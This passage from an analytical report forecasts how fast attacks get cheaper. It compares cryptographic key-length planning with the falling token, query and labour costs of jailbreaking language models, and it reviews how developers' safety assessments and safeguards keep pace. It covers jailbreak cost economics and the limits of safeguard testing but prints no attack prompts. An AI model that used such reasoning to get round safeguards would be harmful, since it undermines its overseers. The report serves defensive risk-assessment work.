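The fractions are the number of doublings per year in computing power per dollar and in budgets. A company that wanted protection until 2020 would calculate

56 + 38 × 0.767 = 85.1

and round up to 86 bits. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 25 of the added bits and larger budgets for about four. Lenstra and Verheul estimate that a machine able to break an 86-bit key in a day in 2020 would cost at least $555 million, compared with $40 million for DES in 1982. The price rises because they assume that attackers get richer.

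RSA needs much longer keys than symmetric ciphers do. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can break it. Factoring methods find them far faster than exhaustive search, and mathematicians keep improving those methods. Lenstra and Verheul found that over 25 years, better algorithms had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware.

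They started from a 512-bit RSA key that researchers broke in 1999 and calculated that a key would need 1,881 bits in 2020. Without the assumption that algorithms would improve, the same formula gives about 1,380 bits, so the assumption adds about 500 bits. It had some support, since starting from factoring records set in 1988 or 1994 gave similar results.

The method accounts only for steady progress. Lenstra and Verheul warn that "a single bright idea" could make a popular system far weaker or useless, as happened in the 1980s when a new attack broke a family of ciphers based on the knapsack problem. They also say nearly all the security failures they had seen came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords, which a longer key wouldn't fix.

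### Forecasting the price of a SHA-1 collision

The hash function SHA-1 is a test case for such forecasts. A hash function reduces a document of any length to a short fingerprint, which for SHA-1 is 160 bits long. Digital signatures usually cover only the fingerprint, so an attacker who can make two documents with the same fingerprint (a collision) can get a signature on a harmless one and attach it to the other.

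In October 2012, *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reprinted a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel. The best known attack needed about 2^60 SHA-1 operations, and Walker estimated that each would take 2^14 processor cycles. The total, 2^74 cycles, would take one server 8,192 years. At about $350 a year to rent a server, a collision would cost $2.77 million. Walker then assumed that rents would stay the same while servers doubled in speed every 18 months.

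The table compares this forecast with later costs. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 apply Walker's formula to years the original post skipped.

| Year | Forecast | Reported cost | Forecast ÷ reported cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 (estimate) | 6–9 |
| 2017 | $275,000 | about $100,000 (first collision) | about 3 |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 (estimate) | about 6 |

The 2015 range comes from researchers who had broken the inner part of SHA-1, as SecurityWeek reported. According to Methics' *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated*, the same team's full collision in 2017 confirmed an estimate of around $100,000. The 2020 figure comes from a paper by Leurent and Peyrin, summarised in Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020). The paper also puts the cost of a chosen-prefix collision at $45,000. This is a harder attack in which the attacker can choose two different openings for the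 documents. Walker's similar forecast of $43,000 in 2021 was for an ordinary collision, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The forecast was consistently too high. On Walker's curve, the cost of a collision would not have fallen to $11,000 until 2024, four years after Leurent and Peyrin's estimate. Walker had expected the forecast to be too high because the calculation left out graphics cards, custom chips and any improvement in the attack itself. The 2015 researchers used 64 graphics processors, and according to Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack*, a new graphics-card technique made the attack more efficient. Graphics cards were developed mainly for games, so SHA-1 is an early case of general efficiency research making an attack cheaper.

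Walker's result was also partly lucky, because some errors in its inputs cancelled out and made the final forecast more accurate than the inputs. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that SHA-1 took about 2^8 cycles per operation on a recent chip, which would make the 2012 figure more than 50 times too high. But Walker's number of operations may have been too low. *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY* (Jovanovic, 2015) gives a range of 2^60.3 to 2^65.3, and the top of that range is almost 40 times Walker's number. Another reader thought the rented server was about ten times weaker than Walker had assumed.

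### Setting a retirement date

A standard has to be retired well before an attack on it becomes affordable, because organisations need years to replace it and some data must stay secret for years afterwards. Someone could copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once the attack is cheap enough. Suppose a hospital expects attackers to be able to break its cipher by 2045. If it needs five years to change its systems and must protect each patient's records for 15 years, it should start the change in 2025.

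Standards bodies publish minimum key sizes with end dates. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, collects several of them:

| Body | Period | Minimum for ciphers | Minimum for RSA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NIST (United States) | 2019–2030 | 112 bits | 2,048 bits |
| ANSSI (France) | 2021–2030 | 128 bits | 2,048 bits |
| BSI (Germany) | 2023–2026 | 128 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Lenstra and Verheul's formula | until 2030 | 93 bits | 2,493 bits |

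NIST, ANSSI and BSI all ask for longer cipher keys than Lenstra and Verheul would. BSI also requires longer RSA keys than they would, but NIST and ANSSI accept shorter ones. Experts disagree about how large the margin should be, even with decades of evidence.

SHA-1 was retired with little time to spare. In 2012, NIST advised against using it where collisions matter. Most browser makers chose 1 January 2017 to stop accepting website certificates signed with it, and CIO's *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say* reports that they based the date on the falling cost of the attack. The first public collision came in 2017. By the 2015 estimate, someone with $120,000 could have produced one before the deadline, which is why the researchers wanted an earlier date.

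### Thirty-nine years of progress in 60 hours

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a much larger jump than a price trend would predict. Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK is post-quantum, meaning it was designed to withstand future quantum computers.

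The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, hardware progress would take 39 years to cut the cost of an attack by the same factor. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of tokens, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a specialist in this kind of cryptography.

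Nobody uses HAWK yet, and its larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security but remove many of HAWK's advantages over rival schemes.

The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher NIST adopted in 2001. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with only seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but the attacker must still obtain the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which is impossible in practice.

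The AES result was also much harder to check. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the key. A theoretical speed-up needs a proof, and an expert has to check that the proof covers the right claim.

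Sudden breaks happened before AI could search for attacks. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier post-quantum candidate that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. But people can now pay for tokens to have AI do part of the search. At a fifth of the token price, the same HAWK search would cost $20,000, so more people could afford to look for the next sudden advance.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) reported the more serious finding that unreleased models had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which suggests that the problem lies in older systems for exchanging keys and signing data. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports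 that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computation.

Three days before the statement, the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward by years, to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants systems that can change algorithms easily. Being able to change algorithms protects against surprises that a longer key may not cover.

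The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking ciphers just as the world is choosing new ones, so researchers can find many of the flaws in the new ciphers before anyone depends on them.

### Why an AI model has no key length

AI developers can't copy this method directly, because they have no setting that raises the cost of an attack by a known amount. In cryptography, moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit one multiplies the work of exhaustive search by almost 5 × 10²¹, with little extra burden on the user. A 128-bit key would be long enough until 2075 by Lenstra and Verheul's formula. A developer who adds a larger monitor or more adversarial training has to attack the resulting system to find out how much the change helped.

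Researchers also have no agreed best attack to base a forecast on. Walker and Jovanovic could argue about the number of operations in a SHA-1 collision because they were discussing the same published attack. A jailbreak might come from a random search, a helper model that rewrites prompts, or an expert with a new idea, and the cheapest method can change from one model to the next. A price trend for one method is therefore of little use for predicting the costs of an attacker who uses another.

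Cryptographers' estimates also rest on incomplete proofs. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that breaking RSA always requires factoring. But cryptographers have proved that to break some other systems, an attacker must solve a particular mathematical problem, so decades of failed attempts at that problem are evidence that those systems are secure. No such proofs exist for language models, so a week of failed jailbreaks is weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

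AI providers do have the advantage of speed. The browsers' deadline came more than four years after NIST's advice on SHA-1, because millions of websites and devices had to change. If an attack suddenly gets cheaper, the provider of a closed model can add a safeguard for every customer within days.

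## How fast costs have fallen and how to forecast them

Forecasting the cost of an attack requires a yearly rate of change for each term in the cost identity. Researchers have mostly measured one term, the price of running a model. Their estimates range from almost no decline to a 900-fold decline per year, largely because the studies held different things constant.

### Price per token

In 2025, Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and found the cheapest model that could match each score at later dates. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Matching GPT-4's score on the science test GPQA got 40 times cheaper each year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and 21 months later Phi 4, a small open-weight model, beat its score for $0.12.

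The 900-fold figure is for GPT-4o's score on the same test and comes from just four models released over seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, which would be about 900-fold over a year at the same pace. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

The price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens to reason through each answer, each answer costs twice as much.

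### Price per test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by measuring the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they found in archived web pages from April 2024 onwards. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × time in years + error

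The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more. It uses the odds of a correct answer because a score can't go above 100%. β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time, and that price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. For GPQA, β₂ is about −1.67, so the yearly factor is e^1.67, or about 5.3. If a model that scores 70% costs $10 to test this year, the cheapest model with that score should cost about $1.90 to test next year.

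In the main results, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer would ignore it. The table gives the yearly reduction factors:

| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
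| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | too few models | too few models |

A factor below 1 is a price rise, so the software data are consistent with no progress at all.

The last two columns separate technical progress from other causes of falling prices. Competition should already keep the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of serving them. On the mathematics test, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for all models, which suggests that shrinking profit margins explain part of the overall fall. Hardware with the same performance also got about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, a roughly threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

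How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Among models in the highest band of GPQA scores, prices fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of high-scoring models may have used distillation and sparse designs more. An attacker who needs a helper model only to rephrase prompts may therefore see prices fall much more slowly than one who needs expert answers about science.

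Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they counted all the tokens a model used, started a year later and so missed the rapid early price cuts, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### What prices did in 2026

The decline continued into 2026. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), that is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries fell.

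Costs in individual cases can fall much faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA for about 30 cents per question. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question, roughly 725 times less. This is a drop of about 80-fold a year, six times Roodman's average rate.

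List prices fall far more slowly without adjustment for quality than with it. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. For flagship models, the fitted line halved every 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation, so there was almost no trend. This is partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so models whose prices fall to $5 or less drop out of the group.

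The prices customers actually pay follow a different trend, because customers can switch models. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms paid per token had fallen 41% since March, based on data from the payments company Ramp. If that pace lasted, the price would fall 2.9-fold in a year. But no single token price covers all activity, as Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication*.

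| Price measured | Source | Reduction factor per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Per token, for a fixed score | Epoch AI | 9–900 |
| Per benchmark run, for a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Roodman | 13 |
| Economy list prices | Du | 1.9 |
| Mid-tier list prices | Du | 1.6 |
| Flagship list prices | Du | 1.2 |
| Average price firms pay per token | Roytburg | 2.9 |

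The first three rows apply to an attacker who can use any good enough model. Du's flagship row is closer for an attacker who has to break the newest flagship, although it too combines many different models.

Someone who copies a model also pays for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. This is close to the threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for running models.

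### From $10,000 to $100

The first term of the cost identity is a product, so its yearly reduction factors multiply. If the price per token falls by a factor of r₁ each year and the number of attempts by r₂, then

cost after t years = cost today ÷ (r₁ × r₂)^t

Taking logarithms gives the time until an attack that costs C today comes within a budget of B:

years = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ (ln r₁ + ln r₂)

A third factor, such as shorter prompts, would add its own logarithm to the second bracket. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in tokens today and the attacker has $100. The cost has to fall 100-fold for the attacker to afford it, and ln(100) is 4.61.

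| Price per token | Number of attempts | Combined factor per year | Years until $100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Falls 5-fold a year | Falls 2-fold a year | 10 | 2.0 |
| Falls 1.7-fold a year | Falls 2-fold a year | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Falls 1.7-fold a year | Stays the same | 1.7 | 8.7 |

The two price rates come from Gundlach and colleagues, but the twofold fall in attempts is an assumption. No one has measured a long-run rate for jailbreaks of language models. The number of queries needed to attack the image classifier Inception v3 fell twentyfold from 2018 to 2025, an average of 1.5-fold a year, but almost all of that progress came by the end of 2019.

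Fixed costs change the answer completely. Suppose $2,000 of the $10,000 pays for skilled labour, which doesn't get cheaper, and the other $8,000 falls tenfold a year:

| Years from now | Tokens | Labour | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| 2 | $80 | $2,000 | $2,080 |
| 3 | $8 | $2,000 | $2,008 |

The attack never costs as little as $100, however cheap tokens become. An attacker with $2,500 could afford it after 1.2 years, because the token bill only has to fall from $8,000 to $500.

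If AI tools also halved the labour cost every year, the total would reach $100 after about 4.3 years. By then the tokens would cost less than 40 cents, so the date would depend almost entirely on labour. A forecaster should therefore forecast each cost separately and add the results, instead of applying a single rate to the whole attack.

### How wrong the forecast could be

Prices don't fall at the same rate every year. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how large forecast errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

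ln(next year's cost) = ln(this year's cost) − d + shock

The drift d is the average yearly fall, and the shock is a random amount with a typical size of σ. A shock moves the starting point for every later year, so an unusually large price cut in 2027 lowers the forecast for 2030 as well. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, a simple version of the model gives a typical error of

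σ × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term, τ, reflects shocks that add up over time. The second, τ² ÷ m, arises because the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and an error in that estimate throws the forecast off by more each year. More data shrinks only the second term.

Suppose we have three years of data on the attack whose cost falls tenfold a year and includes no labour. If a typical year's cost differs from the trend by a factor of two, then σ = ln(2).

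| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% band | Chance that the cost is $100 or less |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $1,000 | $270–$3,700 | under 1% |
| 2 | $100 | $12–$800 | 50% |
| 3 | $10 | $0.61–$163 | 91% |

There is an even chance that the attack will already cost $100 by the two-year mark, so a developer who wants to act before then should plan for an earlier date. The true bands should also be wider than these, because three years of data are too little to measure σ well. Walker's SHA-1 forecasts missed by a similar amount, coming out about three to nine times too high.

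### When experience matters more than time

Costs can also fall with experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described a learning curve for aircraft, in which cost depends on the number built so far:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

With b = 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%. If a tester needs ten hours for a first jailbreak of some chatbot, the second would take eight hours, the fourth 6.4 and the eighth 5.1. Taking a year off would not make the next jailbreak any faster, because the cost falls only with experience.

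If production grows at a steady rate, a learning curve and a time trend give the same forecast. They differ when growth speeds up or slows down, or when experience with one target is of little use on the next. The choice of method therefore depends on the term:

| Term | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helper models | Random walk with drift | The attacker can switch between many competing models |
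| Own hardware | Random walk, or a learning curve based on chips made | Long records exist for both |
| Target's price per token | Price list and a few scenarios | One company sets it and changes it in steps |
| Number of queries | Learning curve based on research into that target | A new target or safeguard removes some of the experience |
| Labour | Learning curve based on attacks carried out | The same people and software get quicker with practice |
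| Access | Scenarios | It depends on the provider's rules |

GPT-5.6 Luna shows why a smooth trend is a poor fit for prices, which can fall suddenly. According to Woolf, OpenAI announced the model on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to $0.20 on 30 July. A forecast that the price would fall fivefold in a year would have been right about the size of the cut but 11 months late.

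### Reasons to expect faster declines

AI models now do part of the research that makes AI cheaper. In a short study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done. If AI doubled the pace of every kind of efficiency research, all the logarithms in the formula would double, and the cost of the $10,000 attack would fall to $100 in one year instead of two. Costs will probably fall more slowly than this, because researchers also need more chips for their experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide.

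OpenAI has published data that may show such an acceleration. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

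The connection to cost is indirect because it depends on what produced the gain. If better training methods did, developers can probably build smaller models that match today's large ones, and the price of a given level of quality will fall faster. If OpenAI mainly trained larger models, each token could cost more to serve. The loss curve alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The cause of the break is also in doubt. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that ordinary events are enough to explain it. In this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then benefited all at once from two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power. If so, the steep part of the line is a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,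 but expects progress to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Two broader, composite indexes of capability continued on trend without the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That stage teaches models to solve problems and write code, which is much of what an attacker would want from them.

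Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single linear trend. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, roughly twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist attributes both gains to training models to reason and does not consider the later one evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

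If reasoning produced much of the gain, the gain is less useful for forecasting cheaper attacks, because a model that reasons for longer also uses more tokens. For now, a forecaster could reasonably keep the measured rates of price decline as the central case and double them for the fast case. Ten months of loss data from one company are too little to justify a sevenfold increase.

### Reasons to expect slower declines

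Computing capacity is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, and demand about tenfold. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 even as token prices fell sharply.

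We can use the learning curve to estimate how much a chip shortage could slow the fall in token prices. Suppose prices fall fivefold a year because companies serve ten times as many tokens each year and get better at it. If scarce chips held that growth to 3.5-fold, prices would fall only 2.4-fold a year on the same curve. The $10,000 attack would then take 2.9 years to reach $100 instead of two.

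Competition has so far pushed prices down despite the shortage. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can cut prices by reducing its profit margin only until the margin is gone. According to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), DeepSeek cut its V4-Pro prices by 75% in May, and an unnamed industry insider said the company's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity. If so, further cuts would have to come from cheaper power or more efficient serving. The open-weight rates of 4.6 and 4.7 are therefore safer for forecasts of several years than the rate of 11.7 for all models on the mathematics test.

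Prices can also go up. Global Times mentions a round of increases early in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to $0.75 per million input tokens but plans to return to $1.50 on 1 January. Anthropic also scheduled an increase for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3, but cancelled it in August.

Longer reasoning can use up what an attacker saves per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though any given score became much cheaper to reach. Testers kept choosing larger models that reasoned for longer, and a single run of SWE-bench Verified could cost thousands of dollars. An attacker who always wants the best helper model may likewise spend as much as before and get better help.

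Unlike most buyers, an attacker also faces someone who is trying to raise the cost. If a new safeguard multiplies the number of attempts by k, it delays the attack by

ln(k) ÷ (ln r₁ + ln r₂)

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that makes an attack need ten times as many attempts. If the cost of the attack is falling tenfold a year, it returns to its original level after one year. If the cost is falling 1.7-fold a year, that takes 4.3 years. A developer who could add a similarly effective safeguard every year would keep the cost constant in the first case and raise it almost sixfold a year in the second.

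Patching a known jailbreak has a similar effect, because attackers have to start searching again. Labour costs can rise too, since some jailbreaks that once took experts minutes now take hours. But a new attack that needs a tenth as many attempts would cancel out a safeguard that had raised the number tenfold. Because the number of attempts can jump up or down in this way, a forecaster should redo the calculation whenever a developer changes the safeguards or someone publishes a better attack.

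### Counting the same gain twice

A provider's token price already reflects the cost of its chips, so a forecaster who multiplies a fall in token prices by an improvement in hardware counts the hardware improvement twice. In the slowest case in the earlier table, prices fall 1.7-fold a year and nothing else changes. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 1.43 would wrongly shorten that forecast from 8.7 years to 5.2.

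The hardware factor, which reflects changes in the cost of chips, applies only when the attacker buys them. The forecaster can then multiply the threefold gain from algorithms by that factor. For an attacker who rents chips, the forecaster needs the actual trend in rental prices. If those prices rose 20% in a year, the threefold gain would shrink to 2.5-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs, so their rates already include any change in the number of tokens a model uses. Multiplying them by a separate saving from shorter answers would count that saving twice.

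### Using the wrong price for a new target

The most serious mistake is to apply a quality-adjusted rate to a model that the attacker can't replace. Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall applies only to attackers who can switch models. Those who have to attack OpenAI's newest flagship have not seen a comparable fall in price. According to Woolf, GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same price as GPT-5.5, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, costs more.

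For the $10,000 attack, with the number of attempts halving each year, the two assumptions give very different dates:

| Assumption about the target's price | Years until $100 |
|---|---:|
| Falls 13-fold a year | 1.4 |
| Stays the same | 6.6 |

Even the 6.6-year estimate assumes that each new flagship is no harder to break than the last. If a new model needs three times as many attempts and its tokens cost twice as much, the $10,000 attack would cost $60,000 on that model. At the same rate of progress in search, the cost would then take 9.2 years to fall to $100.

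## Whether safety assessments should track efficiency progress

Before releasing a model, a developer usually assesses what harm it could help someone do and how hard its safeguards are to get past. People may then use the model for years while the cost of attacking it falls. A finding of low risk can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

The argument has three premises:

1. Testers assess a model on a particular date with a limited budget.
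2. The model stays in use after that date.
3. Meanwhile, it gets cheaper to attack the model or to draw dangerous work out of it.

Suppose testers spend $1,000 trying to get a model to break into a practice network. They fail, but would have succeeded with $4,000. If the cost of the attack halves every year, anyone with $1,000 can succeed two years later. How soon a real assessment becomes outdated depends heavily on whether the developer hosts the model or has published its weights.

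### A limited test of a model that stays in use

Developers accept the first premise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. AISI also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. Testers also sometimes omit existing methods. In the change log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as generating several answers and keeping the best, though it considered the risk of a large underestimate low.

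An open-weight model needs more thorough testing because attackers can retrain it. OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning the model during testing if the company will release the weights. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that a model with public weights might never pass a test of its safeguards, since fine-tuning probably removes them easily. Judging such a model low-risk therefore has to depend on what the model can't do.

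The second premise also holds more strongly for open-weight models, whose copies can circulate indefinitely. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it or improve its safeguards, but neither step affects a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore left some margin for the possibility that a model would be stolen in the months after testing, or that customers would modify it through the company's fine-tuning service.

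### Which cost declines apply to an old model

The price statistics support the third premise less than they appear to, because quality-adjusted prices fall mostly through newer models replacing older ones. Someone who keeps attacking the same model benefits only from better chips, better serving and better tools around the model.

Those tools can still make a large difference, as AISI's improved scaffold did on cyber tasks. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, AISI found that the newest models with a basic scaffold had historically scored below the previous generation's best agent. A test with a basic scaffold could therefore miss an improvement larger than the next model release would bring.

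Attackers benefit from all these efficiency gains when a model is open-weight. The provider of a hosted model can offset the gains with stronger safeguards, so the cost of an attack may even rise.

Newer models also limit how much an expired assessment matters. By the time an old open-weight model can break into the practice network for $1,000, a newer one may do it for $50. Withdrawing the old model would then change little, even if it were possible. Developers call this comparison a marginal risk analysis. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. A developer deciding what to do about its own model needs to know the cost of attacking that model, while a hospital or a government needs to know the lowest cost across all models.

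### What the EU Code of Practice provides

AI companies can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires providers of the most advanced models to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, again before updating their report on the model. Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on time or on the computation available for running the model.

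Providers must also review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to believe it is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A much cheaper attack could be such a ground. Samwald and colleagues also list forecasts of algorithmic efficiency as a way to gather background information on a risk.

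The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight companies, including Google DeepMind, with the Code's rules on elicitation, which require testers to use state-of-the-art methods and match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. It mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But a test that matches what an attacker can afford this year may fall short next year if the attacker can then afford more.

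A safety margin could cover that difference. Gilbert + Tobin reports that providers must quantify one that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations. Providers can also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. This saves work, but a hacking test with a small token limit may no longer be appropriate after a year of falling prices.

### Anthropic's abandoned numbers

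The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was more precise. It called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold scaling buffer between a model and a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, saying that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer.

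The 2025 version still required Anthropic to reassess a model thoroughly once six months of improvements in elicitation (fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds) had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no measure of how much the improvements helped. Testers also made informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would raise test results before the next round of testing.

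The current version, in force since July 2026, replaces that trigger with a schedule. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly available models, including older ones. The policy sets no elicitation budget and no numerical margin, and it doesn't require Anthropic to rerun old tests with newer tools.

One of its danger thresholds does include a cost. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model that could do all their work at eight times their cost would not qualify, but it would if its running cost fell by 40%, which would bring the ratio down to 4.8.

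### OpenAI's foreseeable conditions

OpenAI's testers use a model's highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that hardly ever refuses. The company monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", not at fixed intervals. It normally requires no additional safety measures for a quantized or distilled version of a model that stayed below its "High" danger threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This rule is reasonable for assessing what the model can do, but a compressed copy also costs less to run, so more people may be able to afford the same capability.

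Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, OpenAI records why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. One such condition could be that the cost of an attack falls below a stated amount.

The company also applies "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.

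| | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Matches likely attackers | Provider quantifies it | Full assessment before the model report is updated, lighter tests at chosen trigger points |
| Anthropic | No set budget | No number | Risk report every 3–6 months |
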